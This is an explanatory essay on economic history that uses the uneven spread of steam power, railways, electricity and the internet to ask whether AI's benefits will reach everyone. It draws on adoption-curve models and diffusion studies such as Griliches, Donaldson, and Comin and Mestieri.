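# Will AI's benefits reach everyone? What the uneven spread of steam, railways, electricity, the internet and smartphones shows

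## What would an even spread of a technology look like?

Steam power, railways, electricity, the internet and the smartphone each changed how people work and live, and each reached some places long before others. Artificial intelligence (AI) now looks set to join them, and governments and companies often promise that its benefits will reach everyone. Judging that promise against the record of the older technologies requires a few terms and some idea of what "even" means, because a technology can reach people evenly in one respect and very unevenly in another.

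Economists call a technology of this sort a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea in the 1990s, gave it three features: many sectors of the economy use the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that take it up. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists the same features in its definition and counts AI as a general-purpose technology. In a few years, AI has moved from making predictions to writing text and then to carrying out series of tasks on its own, and people have used it to build new tools for medical imaging and weather forecasting.

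Further inventions strongly affect how evenly the benefits of a general-purpose technology spread, because the good it does in a country that imports it depends on what people then build around it. The things a technology needs in order to be useful are called complements. They include a power supply, trained workers, data in the local language and a new factory layout. Complements can cost far more than the technology itself. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that a firm's full cost of adopting a system of networked computers was about ten times the price of the hardware.

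Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or across countries over time. Hall describes it as the process by which people and firms adopt a new technology or replace an older one with it. She adds that the technology usually changes as it spreads, because users find faults and makers fix them.

### Access, use and gain

Having access to a technology, using it and gaining from it are different things, as the example of a washing machine shows. A household has access to one if a shop within reach sells it at a price the household can pay, and if the home has running water and a socket. It uses the machine if it buys one and runs it, whether daily or once a fortnight. What it gains depends on what it does with the machine and the time saved. One family might do more paid work, while another just washes its clothes more often. The woman who used to take in the first family's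 laundry loses that income, whether or not she ever owns a machine. A census taker who found a washing machine in every home would know that every household had access, but would know little about how much they used the machines and nothing about whether they gained.

Researchers who study the internet make similar distinctions. Scheerder, van Deursen and van Dijk, in *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes*, separate a first-level digital divide in access from a second-level divide in skills and use and a third-level divide in what people get out of it. People can be equal on one of these and unequal on another. In *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) concluded that the internet did more for people of higher social status because of what they achieved online, not how extensively they used it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026)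 raises a similar concern that if some people use AI for work and schooling and others for leisure, their economic fortunes could diverge in the long run. This is still a conjecture, but the divergence could happen even if everyone used AI for the same number of hours.

### The adoption curve

Plot the share of people who have adopted a technology against time, and the line usually looks like a stretched letter S. It creeps along the bottom, climbs steeply and then flattens. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

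p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of people who have adopted the technology by year t, and K is the ceiling where that share settles. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half of K, and b sets the speed of adoption.

Zvi Griliches, an economist at the University of Chicago, brought this curve into economics through a study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began to plant in the 1930s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) describes the seed's spread in each region by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. At a speed of 1, adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and at 0.5 it takes eight. Speeds vary widely. According to Hall, the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, and the video recorder took less than ten. If the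 ceiling for both was every household, the speed was below 0.055 for the washer and above 0.22 for the recorder.

One explanation for the S-shape is that people hear of a technology from neighbours who already have it. Adoption is slow at first because few people can spread the word, and slow at the end because few are left to tell. The formula fits this account, since it implies that growth at any moment is b × p × (1 − p/K), which is the speed, times the share who have the technology, times the fraction of the ceiling still to be filled. With b = 0.5 and a ceiling of 100%, adoption grows by about half a percentage point a year at 1%, by 12.5 points a year at 50%, and by about half a point a year again at 99%.

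The rival account doesn't depend on learning. People differ in how much they would benefit, with most somewhere near the middle, and each buys once the price drops below what the technology is worth to them. As the price falls, a few people buy first, then the majority, then the rest. Hall notes that the two accounts reinforce each other, and the spread of hybrid corn supports both. Farmers switched faster where hybrid seed raised profits more, but they also doubted the seed, and almost none planted a whole crop with it on the first try. Such caution makes sense because, as Hall points out, buyers are choosing between adopting now and adopting later, and they can't recover the money and effort they put into learning a new technique. Early versions are also often only slightly better than what people already have.

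### Two countries on the same curve

Suppose a technology spreads at the same speed in two countries (b = 0.5) and everyone in both eventually adopts it (K = 100%). The leader reaches its midpoint in year 10 and the follower in year 15, so the only difference between them is a five-year delay. If the follower's ceiling were 50% instead, half its people would never adopt the technology.

| Year | Leader | Follower, ceiling 100% | Gap (points) | Ratio | Follower, ceiling 50% | Gap (points) | Ratio |
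|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6% | 0.7% | 6.9 | 11.3 | 0.3% | 7.3 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 7.6% | 42.4 | 6.6 | 3.8% | 46.2 | 13.2 |
| 12.5 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 55.5 | 3.5 | 11.1% | 66.6 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 92.4% | 50.0% | 42.4 | 1.8 | 25.0% | 67.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 6.9 | 1.1 | 46.2% | 53.1 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 2.0 |

(Gaps and ratios come from the unrounded figures.)

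In the first case, the follower country is only late. Between year 5 and year 12.5, the gap in adoption between the two countries grows from 7 percentage points to 55, while the ratio of the leader's adoption to the follower's falls from 11 to 3.5. A politician who says the divide is widening and a company that says it is closing could both be right. After year 12.5 both measures shrink, and by year 20 adoption is 99% in the leading country and 92% in the follower.

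The countries can also be compared by the share of people without the technology. In year 20, fewer than 1 person in 100 lacks it in the leading country, against almost 8 in 100 in the follower. The follower's share is 11 times the leader's, up from less than twice in year 10. Early on, the ratio of users reveals differences that look small in percentage points, since 7.6% against 0.7% is a gap of only 7 points. Later, the ratio of users makes the countries look alike, and the share of people without the technology becomes more informative.

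A third option is to measure the gap in years. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) describes a method that counts the years since the United States last used a technology as much as another country uses it now. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years. In the example, the late follower is five years behind at every date, which describes its position better than the points or the ratio. The follower with the low ceiling keeps falling further behind on this measure, because it never reaches the level the leader passed in year 10.

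The choice of date matters too, because comparing two technologies the same number of years after launch mixes up how fast each one spread with how unequally it spread. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compares them at the same level of use instead. For each of 16 European countries, he took the share of people who used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) in 2025, found the year in which a similar share had used the internet, and compared the gaps in use between people with high and low formal education. In most of the 16, the gap was smaller for AI both in percentage points and as a ratio. In Malta, 71.5% of highly educated people and 14.9% of the least educated used generative AI in 2025, compared with 91.6% and 28.4% for the internet in 2007. The gap there was smaller for AI in percentage points (57 against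 63) but larger as a ratio (4.8 against 3.2).

### Late, or never?

At a single date, a country that is adopting late can look the same on all of these measures as one that will level off at a lower share. In year 12.5 the late follower stands at 22%, and so would a country with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint just before year 13. By year 20 the first would have reached 92% and the second 49%.

Several early readings do little to distinguish a delay from a lower ceiling. While adoption is low, growth is close to exponential, so halving the ceiling has almost the same effect as moving the midpoint later by ln 2 / b, which is 1.4 years in the example. The ceiling only shows once growth begins to slow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin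 America, which is roughly where the leader and the late follower stand in year 10. Those figures fit a delay of a few years and a permanent shortfall equally well.

Some regions adopted hybrid corn later than others, and some stopped at a lower level. In 1959, farmers planted hybrid seed on nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, the main growing region around Iowa and Illinois. The share was well below that in the deep South and in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota. It was still rising in the South, towards a ceiling that Griliches put at 70 to 80%, but had already levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western areas. Yields there were so low and variable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation.

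Those western farmers had looked at the seed, and most had good reason not to plant it on poor land, so it would be odd to call them deprived. People's needs differ, so an even spread cannot simply mean the same K everywhere. A low ceiling is a concern when it comes from something the people affected would change if they could, such as a missing complement or a price they can't afford. Ceilings can also change. Griliches expected the ceilings he estimated to move as breeders produced better hybrids, and in general a shortfall lasts only as long as its causes.

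The curve also tracks only how many people have adopted a technology, so a person who sends one message a month counts the same as a person who uses it all day. Comin and Mestieri use the example of payment cards, where the number of transactions per head is the share of people with a card multiplied by the number of transactions each cardholder makes. When the measure includes this intensity of use, the S-shape often disappears. They report that the logistic curve fitted badly in 53% of the 3,921 pairs of technology and country that researchers could test. Two countries can therefore both reach K = 100% and still differ several times over in how much they use the technology. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) finds that over two centuries poor countries' adoption lags, the years they waited for a technology to arrive, moved closer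 to those of rich countries, while long-run levels of use moved apart.

### If a copy costs almost nothing

There is a reasonable argument that digital technologies should spread more evenly. A second steam engine takes about as much iron and labour as the first, but a computer program or trained AI model is information, so it can be copied with almost no materials or labour and without anyone giving it up. If cost is what delays adoption, the follower should reach its midpoint soon after the leader, and its ceiling should rise towards 100%.

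The premise holds for the copy itself, but its user still needs a device, electricity and usually a connection, and cheap copies don't make those cheaper. Running an AI model also takes processing power every time someone asks it a question, so answering a billion questions costs a substantial amount even though copying the model costs almost nothing. An owner can charge more than a copy costs to make, or refuse to supply some customers. This is organised scarcity, a limit that someone sets and enforces.

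An even spread also depends on whether a technology fits local conditions, as hybrid corn shows. The idea behind hybrid corn was information too, and it went back at least to 1918, but breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality's growing season, insects and diseases. Good seed therefore reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay, because suitable seed had not yet been developed for them.

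An AI model can be moved between places in a way that seed could not, but it may still suit the new place badly. The World Bank describes a medical tool, trained on data from high-income countries, that recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned the norms of richer health systems. Adapting a model is cheaper than building one, though it still takes labor and money. Developers can start from an open-weight model, one whose internal numerical values have been published, and adjust it to local needs. The Bank cites Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia as efforts to fit AI to their regions.

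With corn, the seed companies went first to where they expected to earn most, and farmers there also took up the seed fastest because it raised their profits most. Griliches suspected that many other innovations would spread in the same order. He thought such a lag could by itself cause long-run differences in income between regions, so even a follower that catches up by year 20 may have lost income that doesn't show up in the adoption figures.

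## How far did steam power, railways and electricity spread, and how fast?

Steam engines, like hybrid corn, went first to the people who gained most from them, who in eighteenth-century Britain were the owners of flooded coal mines. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which appeared in the early 1710s, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it. This left a partial vacuum, so air pressure pushed the piston down, and a beam connected to the piston worked a pump. Each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again, so the engine burned a great deal of coal. That hardly mattered at a coal mine. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so its cylinder stayed hot and it used less than half as much coal for the same power.

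Historians have had to count eighteenth-century steam engines one by one. In 1967 John Harris suggested that even 1,330 might be too low a total for the century. John Kanefsky and John Robey listed 2,191 in 1980, and Kanefsky has since added more from newspapers, insurance records and local studies. His *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* (2024) lists over 2,500, plus more than 200 for which the evidence is doubtful. The list is weakest for the small engines that textile mills and other factories installed from the late 1780s, because most of them left little trace. It also records when an engine was put up but not how long it ran.

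### Engines by county

Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann (2011), in *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain*, used a version of the list with 2,279 engines to trace when each county acquired them. By 1800 Northumberland had acquired 163 Newcomen engines and Durham 103, both on the north-eastern coalfield, while most of the South East had acquired almost none. Scotland acquired few engines until about 1760, when the Carron ironworks opened and could cast cylinders. As late as the early 1780s, only four ironworks in Britain could cast them.

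They also fitted S-curves like those in the previous section to each county with at least 10 engines. On average, Newcomen's engine took 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated ceiling, a speed of about 0.06, almost as slow as the clothes washer. Watt's took 18 years, a speed of about 0.24, similar to the video recorder. The ceilings are uncertain because the data stop in 1800, when many counties were still rising towards them. Cumberland's estimated midpoint, for example, is 1878.

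Coal prices explain much of the pattern. Nuvolari and colleagues compared 84 counties over the last quarter of the century, allowing for population, mills, furnaces, water wheels and coal output. They estimate that a county with expensive coal got about six fewer Newcomen engines and about four fewer Watt engines than a similar county with cheap coal. Watt's engine needed less fuel, so it spread further from the coalfields. London, which had to bring its coal in, got 77 of them, more than any county. Skills also mattered, since counties whose residents held more steam patents installed more Newcomen engines. Engines were still more concentrated in some counties than these factors predict, which may mean that some places were better at adopting new machines.

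### How little steam added at first

At first, most of the British economy had no use for a steam engine. Adoption before 1775 was trivial outside mining and iron, according to Kitsikopoulos (2023), *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*. Britain did not have as much steam power as water power until 1830, according to figures in Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, which come largely from Kanefsky's work.

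| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

(Costs are in the money of the day. From 1800 they refer to a textile mill near cheap coal, and in 1760 to a mine.)

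For a long time water power was cheap enough that many mill owners had no reason to switch to steam. The cost of steam power fell sharply only from the 1840s, after engineers learned to make boilers that held high pressure safely. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used nearly half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services had almost none. In the United States, steam overtook water only in the 1860s.

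Crafts estimated that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1850–70. This was its peak, some 80 years after Watt's patent. Between 1760 and 1830 it had never added more than 0.02 points a year. Of the 0.38 points, railways contributed 0.26 and factory and mine engines about 0.12. About half of the engines' contribution came from the growth in horsepower per worker, calculated by multiplying that growth, 5.2% a year, by steam engines' 1.2% share of national income. The other half came from cheaper steam power, which saved the economy 1.2% of national income over the 20 years. By comparison, computers and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when economists were complaining that computers had done nothing for productivity.

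This contradicts an older view, associated with the economist W. W. Rostow, that steam drove a sudden surge of growth in the late eighteenth century. The estimate leaves out spillovers, the gains that steam brought to businesses beyond the power itself. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the major textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been large afterwards, as better engines let factories grow and cluster in cities, but that would strengthen the case that steam's effect came late. Growth accounting also can't show how Britain would have grown without steam. The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that coal eventually freed Britain from the limits of wood, muscle and running water, which can be true even if steam added very little in its first 70 years.

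### Steam outside Britain

Most of the world waited longer. *The Record of the Steam Engine*, a chapter of the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie's 1905 life of Watt, puts steam power in 1840 at 620,000 horsepower in Britain and 760,000 in the United States, together 84% of the 1.65 million worldwide. His totals probably include locomotives and ships, so they can't be compared directly with Kanefsky's. France had 67,000 horsepower in 1850, according to *Total Horse Power of Steam Engines for France*, a series in FRED, the American central bank's data archive. Britain had almost 490,000 and far fewer people, which gave it roughly 12 times as much steam power per person, although the two countries may not have measured horsepower in the same way.

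Lenin's *Notebook “μ”* reproduces industrial figures for the early 1900s from an international statistical bulletin. The United States had 19.4 million steam horsepower in 1905, and Germany had 6.7 million in 1907. Japan had 237,000 in 1907, four times its total 12 years earlier but about a fortieth of Britain's. No other country in Asia or Africa is on the list. Norway had only 79,000, but steam supplied just a quarter of its industrial power. It had plenty of falling water to supply the rest, so Norwegians, like the Kansas farmers who did not adopt hybrid seed, had little reason to want more steam.

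### Railways in Europe and beyond

Railways spread faster than factory steam engines had, and they supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution to British growth when that contribution was at its peak. Britain's first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. The Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* give the length of line open in ten European countries, six of which appear here.

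| Kilometres of railway | 1840 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 2,390 | 14,603 | 25,060 | 30,079 |
| Germany | 469 | 11,089 | 33,838 | 51,678 |
| Russia | 27 | 1,626 | 22,865 | 53,234 |
| Italy | 20 | 2,404 | 9,290 | 16,429 |
| Spain | none | 1,917 | 7,490 | 13,214 |
| Sweden | none | 527 | 5,876 | 11,303 |

Britain had 61% of the railway track in the ten European countries in 1840 and 12% in 1900. Within Europe, a head start of 10 or 20 years made little difference by the end of the century.

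The rest of the world did not catch up in the same way. In 1912, India, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and the Cape Colony (now part of South Africa) had 58% of all the track in Latin America, Asia and Africa, according to *The growth contribution of colonial Indian railways in comparative perspective* (Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán, 2024). That implies about 235,000 km for the three regions together, less than the 258,000 km the ten European countries already had in 1900.

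India had one of the largest railway networks in the world, and more track for its area than Argentina. But it also had 303 million people, so it had only 0.18 km of railway per thousand people, while Argentina had 4.37 km, about 24 times as much. An Indian district could have a railway while most of its people rarely went near a train.

### Who chose the routes in India

Private British companies built India's first trunk lines, but the colonial government guaranteed them a 5% return, so Indian taxpayers bore the risk. The government chose the routes, and taxpayers had no say. Historians widely agree that its motives were military first, then commercial, then humanitarian. Lord Dalhousie, who headed the government, mentioned troops on virtually every page of his 1853 case for a network. His chief engineer, Major Kennedy, wanted cheaper lines that followed rivers and the coast, but Dalhousie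 secured the direct lines he preferred between the provincial capitals. The finished network linked ports to the farming country behind them but left fewer connections between inland places, especially in central and southern India.

*Railroads of the Raj* (Donaldson, 2018) estimates how much railways raised farm income in the Indian districts they reached. Before the railway, bullocks carried most goods, covering no more than 30 km a day. Trains could cover 600 km a day, at a quarter or a fifth of the price of road transport. Donaldson used records of harvests, prices and rainfall to calculate the real value of each district's crops per acre in each year from 1870 to 1930. He then compared the change in a district's farm income after a railway arrived with the change over the same years in districts without one. Across 192 districts, a railway raised real farm income by about 16%, with a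 margin of error from roughly 7% to 26%.

Officials may have sent railways to places that were about to prosper anyway, so Donaldson also looked at more than 40,000 km of lines that officials had planned, and in some cases surveyed in detail, but never built. One set came from a 30-year plan that a viceroy drew up in 1868 and his successor scrapped almost at once because of the cost. If the choice of places explained the gain, districts along these unbuilt lines should have done better too. They didn't, which is strong evidence that railways caused the gain. Cheaper trade seems to account for about half of it, because districts could sell what they grew best and buy the rest from elsewhere.

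The 16% is an average for a district's land and does not show how landlords, tenants and labourers divided the gain. An earlier version of Donaldson's paper also reported that railways harmed neighbouring districts that had none, which the published abstract leaves out. It found that a bad local harvest no longer pushed up prices in a district with a railway, but that price rises spread more easily between districts. Indian witnesses at hearings on the railways complained at the time that merchants used trains to carry grain away to wherever it sold for most, and during the Madras famine of 1877 prices rose five- to eightfold. Trains could bring food to a hungry district that had money to buy it, but they could also take food out of a district that didn't.

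Nationalist critics went further. The historian Romesh Dutt wrote in 1904 that railways "did not add to the produce of the land", and Gandhi thought that they promoted evil. Dutt's remark is compatible with Donaldson's result, because a district can gain from trade without a larger harvest. It is harder to reconcile with Bogart and colleagues' estimate that railways had raised India's income per head by 13.5% by 1912, more than 60% of all its growth since 1860. Railways added about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth in Argentina and the Cape, against 0.24 in India. The gain was smaller in India because freight was a smaller part of the economy, fares were higher relative to wages, and low wages made the hours that passengers saved worth less. That last reason comes partly from the method, which values an hour at what the traveller could have earned in it, so the same time saved counts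 for less when the passenger is poor.

### Lines to mines and ports in Africa

In much of Africa, colonial governments built only a few lines, usually from a port to something they wanted inland. *The Permanent Effects of Transportation Revolutions in Poor Countries* (Jedwab and Moradi, 2016) studies the Gold Coast, now Ghana. The British built the first line to reach the gold mines and to keep control of Kumasi, the capital of the Ashanti, whom they had recently fought. Farmers soon planted cocoa along the track, though the line had not been built for that purpose. Porters had previously carried goods on their heads, which made it too expensive to grow an export crop far from the coast. Towns grew where the cocoa trade was concentrated.

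The railways decayed after independence, and lorries took over most of the traffic, yet the towns along the old lines stayed larger than places that had looked similar before the track arrived. Like Donaldson, Jedwab and Moradi checked their result against lines that planners had proposed but never built. They argue that people and businesses go where others have already settled, so an early advantage can outlast its cause. Places off the line lost more than a few decades of cheap transport, because the next generation's traders and roads also went to the railway towns.

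### Electricity in factories

Electricity spread through American industry much faster than steam had spread through Britain's, but the gains still came late. Thomas Edison's companies opened their first central power stations, in London and New York, in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why factories gained so little from electricity before the 1920s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

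David's answer starts with how a steam-powered factory worked. One engine turned a long shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried its power to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft, so factories tended to be narrow and several storeys high, and a fault in the shaft could stop every machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

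The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread over a single floor, with machines in the order the work required, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. But this required a new building, and most owners had an old one that still worked. American factories already had 140 horsepower for every 100 production workers in 1889, up from 114 in 1869, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*. Owners who had paid for that equipment had good reason to wait until it wore out. Growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, could switch sooner. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, and electricity had to get cheaper. David attributed about half of the 1920s jump in manufacturing productivity growth to the spread of electric motors.

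By this reckoning, electricity took about 40 years to deliver its main boost to the American economy, half as long as steam had taken in Britain. David wanted to show that economists should be patient with computers. Crafts drew nearly the opposite lesson, that computers had brought gains quickly by historical standards and people had expected too much of them. But both agree that the gains were delayed. A factory owner could use electricity for 20 years before gaining much from it.

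### Town, farm and the people still waiting

In the United States, electricity reached towns well before farms. By 1930 about 85% of American homes off the farm had it, compared with only about one farm in ten. Power companies had to run a line past every customer, and a mile of line costs much the same whether it passes 60 houses or 3 farms. If the households along it share the cost, each farm pays 20 times as much as each house. Farmers were also poorer than many townspeople and bought less power once they had it, so companies went first to city markets, much as engine builders had gone to the coalfields. American farms mostly caught up within about 25 years, after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in the 1930s.

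Elsewhere the wait has been far longer. *Tracking SDG7*, a yearly report by the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and other international bodies, counted about 666 million people without electricity in 2023, more than 140 years after Edison's first stations. About 92% of the world's people had it, though that figure can include households whose supply runs little more than a few lights and a phone charger. Some 85% of those without it, about 565 million people, lived in sub-Saharan Africa, almost exactly as many as in 2010. Power companies and governments have connected many homes there since then, which has raised the share of people with electricity, but the population has grown by about as many people as gained it.

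## Why did incomes diverge as technologies reached poor countries sooner?

Steamships reached Indonesia 131 years after their first use in England, while the personal computer reached Vietnam 11 years after its invention in the United States, according to the Center for Global Development. Yet poor countries fell much further behind in income over the same two centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that average income in 17 countries he called Western, including Japan, was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. If new technology drove the West's growth, the shorter delays should have narrowed that gap.

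Comin and Mestieri explain the divergence by separating when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it. Countries outside the West got new technologies with shorter and shorter delays, but they fell further behind Western countries in how intensively they used them.

### Separating a late start from low use

The study uses a data set that Comin compiled with the economist Bart Hobijn, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries. *Technology Adoption* (McCune, 2008) reported that an early version of their method gave an average lag of 47 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri kept the 25 technologies whose records cover both rich and poor countries and go back to the early years of use. These technologies range from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which Comin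 and Mestieri date to 1983, and include railways, telephones, fertiliser and heart surgery. The records measure either equipment, such as telephones, or output, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity.

In simplified form, they fit this equation to each technology in each country:

ln(q / Y) = a + g·t + b·ln(t − τ − D) − c·ln(Y / L) + s

The left side is the natural logarithm of q, the amount of the technology in use in year t, divided by Y, the country's total income (GDP). Dividing by GDP stops a country from counting as a low user merely because its economy is small. On the right, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term a sets the height of the country's curve, and intensity of use is calculated from it. The trend g reflects steady improvement in the technology, and b sets how sharply the curve bends.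 Both are the same in every country. L is population, and c adjusts for the higher wages of richer countries, which make goods more expensive to produce. The term s is a trend that captures whatever affects all technologies at once. Western countries share one such trend, and all other countries share another.

The adoption lag, D, is estimated from the bend in the curve of a technology's use. Use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then slows, and the equation makes growth above the trend equal to b divided by the years since arrival. Suppose b is 1 and the technology was invented in 1900. If a country's use in 1950 is growing 5% a year faster than the trend, the technology arrived 20 years earlier, in 1930, so D is 30 years. If the extra growth is 2.5%, it arrived 40 years earlier, in 1910, so D is 10 years.

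The effect of a late start fades. If two countries differ only in that one started using a technology in 1910 and the other in 1930, the first uses twice as much of it in 1950. By 2110, when they have had it for 200 and 180 years, the first uses only 11% more. A gap that is still large by then must come from a, the height of the curve. Uruguay's 41-year lag behind the United States in electricity, by contrast, reflects both a late start and low use.

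Comin and Mestieri report intensity of use as a percentage of the Western average. They convert the difference in height between adoption curves into the loss of productivity it implies in their model. A figure of 47% therefore means that a technology does about half as much for a country's productivity as it does for the West's, not that the country has 47 telephones for every 100 in the West.

The method depends on b being the same in every country, because a country whose curve naturally bent more sharply would look like a recent adopter. Letting b differ between countries barely changed the results, and in 94% of cases the estimate was not statistically different from the common value.

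### Shorter waits and lower intensity

The average lag across all 25 technologies and all countries is 42 years, and average intensity is 47%.

| Technology | Invention year in the study | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
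| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

(Averages include Western countries. The percentages come from the study's average logarithms.)

Comin and Mestieri then fitted trend lines through all 25 technologies, separately for Western countries and the rest. Their coefficients imply these values:

| Year of invention | Lag, Western (years) | Lag, other countries (years) | Intensity, other countries (West = 100%) |
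|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55% |
| 1885 | 22 | 40 | 40% |
| 1983 | 11 | 14 | 24% |

New technologies used to reach countries outside the West about 42 years later than Western countries, but that gap shrank to 3 years. Over the same period, how intensively non-Western countries used the technologies fell relative to the West, from just over half the Western level to a quarter of it.

The convergence in lags is much better established than the divergence in intensity. Outside the West, a technology's year of invention explains 41% of the variation in lags but only 11% of the variation in intensity. The decline in intensity is also uneven. Telephones, cars, trucks, tractors and harvesters have the lowest intensities of the 25 technologies, and all date from between 1876 and 1912. Computers and mobile phones, which came later, are less unequal. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady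 decline fits the data better than a single, lasting drop around 1860, though neither fits well. Of the two, only a steady decline implies that poor countries will use the next technology even less intensively than the last one.

The World Bank says that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Its main messages give no source for these figures, but the first two closely match Comin and Mestieri's research. In their model, countries outside the West wait around 80 years before they start to benefit from the Industrial Revolution, and their trend line gives those countries a lag of 41 years for a technology from 1882. But their average lag is only 6 years for the internet and 14 for personal computers, so the Bank may be measuring a later stage than first arrival.

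The Bank compares these lags with that of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which drew half its traffic from middle-income countries within six months of its launch. That lag was very short, but the traffic share is weak evidence of how intensively people there used it, since roughly three quarters of the world's people live in those countries.

### From technology to income

Comin and Mestieri put their trend lines into a model of a whole economy to estimate how technology affected income. In the model, a country's income depends on how recent its technologies are and how intensively it uses them. The best available technology improves fast enough to raise income by 0.2% a year until 1765, when James Watt devised his separate condenser, and by 2% a year after that.

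This change alone would have pushed incomes apart. When technology raises income by 0.2% a year, a country 42 years ahead of another is only 9% richer. At 2% a year, the same head start eventually makes it 2.3 times as rich. Countries outside the West had always been behind, but before the Industrial Revolution technology improved too slowly for this to affect their relative incomes much. In a simulation that speeds up technological progress but keeps lags and intensity at their early levels, the income gap widens by a factor of 2.1 by 2000.

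Comin and Mestieri ran their model with lags and intensity changing together, and then with each changing alone. The income gap widens by 32% by 1900 when both change and by 16% when only lags change, so they attribute half of the nineteenth century's divergence to lags and half to intensity. In the twentieth century, falling lags helped poorer countries catch up. Had intensity stayed at its early level, the ratio of Western to other incomes would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. Had lags stayed fixed while intensity fell, the gap would have widened by a factor of 3.5. In the model, the twentieth century's divergence therefore comes from falling intensity, which more than cancelled the benefit of shorter lags.

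In the full simulation, the income gap widens by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in Maddison's figures. Comin and Mestieri estimated in a 2013 working paper that technology accounted for 80% of the divergence. They put it at 75% in the version they finished in 2017 and published in 2018. The published abstract gives no percentage, but attributes a "significant part" of the nineteenth century's divergence to adoption lags and the twentieth century's divergence to intensity of use.

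The 75% figure comes from dividing 2.95 by 3.9. This is an odd way to calculate a share, because a model in which the gap never widened would have a factor of 1 and still "account for" 26%. Growth rates give a better measure. Western income grew 0.75 percentage points a year faster than income elsewhere in Maddison's data and 0.60 points faster in the simulation, so the simulation accounts for 80% of the difference. The fall from 80% to 75% is therefore no reason to trust the result less.

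The model's other assumptions matter more. If all growth comes from improving existing technologies, the gap widens by a factor of 2.5, and if it all comes from new ones, by 3.29. If intensity drops once instead of declining steadily, the factor is 2.63. Technology accounts for most of the divergence in all three cases. But the simulation is less accurate for each group's growth than for the difference between them. It has Western income growing 0.80% a year between 1820 and 1913, compared with Maddison's figure of 1.21%, so it misses about a third of the growth.

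### Does low use make a country poor?

Poor people buy fewer telephones because they have less money. If the equation did not account for that, low intensity would be a result of low income, and using it to explain low income would be circular.

The equation allows for the effect of income on demand, but it assumes that demand for a technology rises by 1% when national income rises by 1%. If demand rises faster than that, the intensity figures include part of the effect of being poor, and the error could grow as incomes diverge. Comin and Mestieri checked this using the long records of the United States, Britain and France, and estimated that demand rose by between 1.6% and 2% for each 1% rise in income. With these values, intensity still diverged, and the share of the income gap attributed to technology fell from 75% to 67%. Reverse causation of this simple kind seems to explain some of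 the original result but not most of it. The check assumes that Kenyans respond to rising income as the British and French did.

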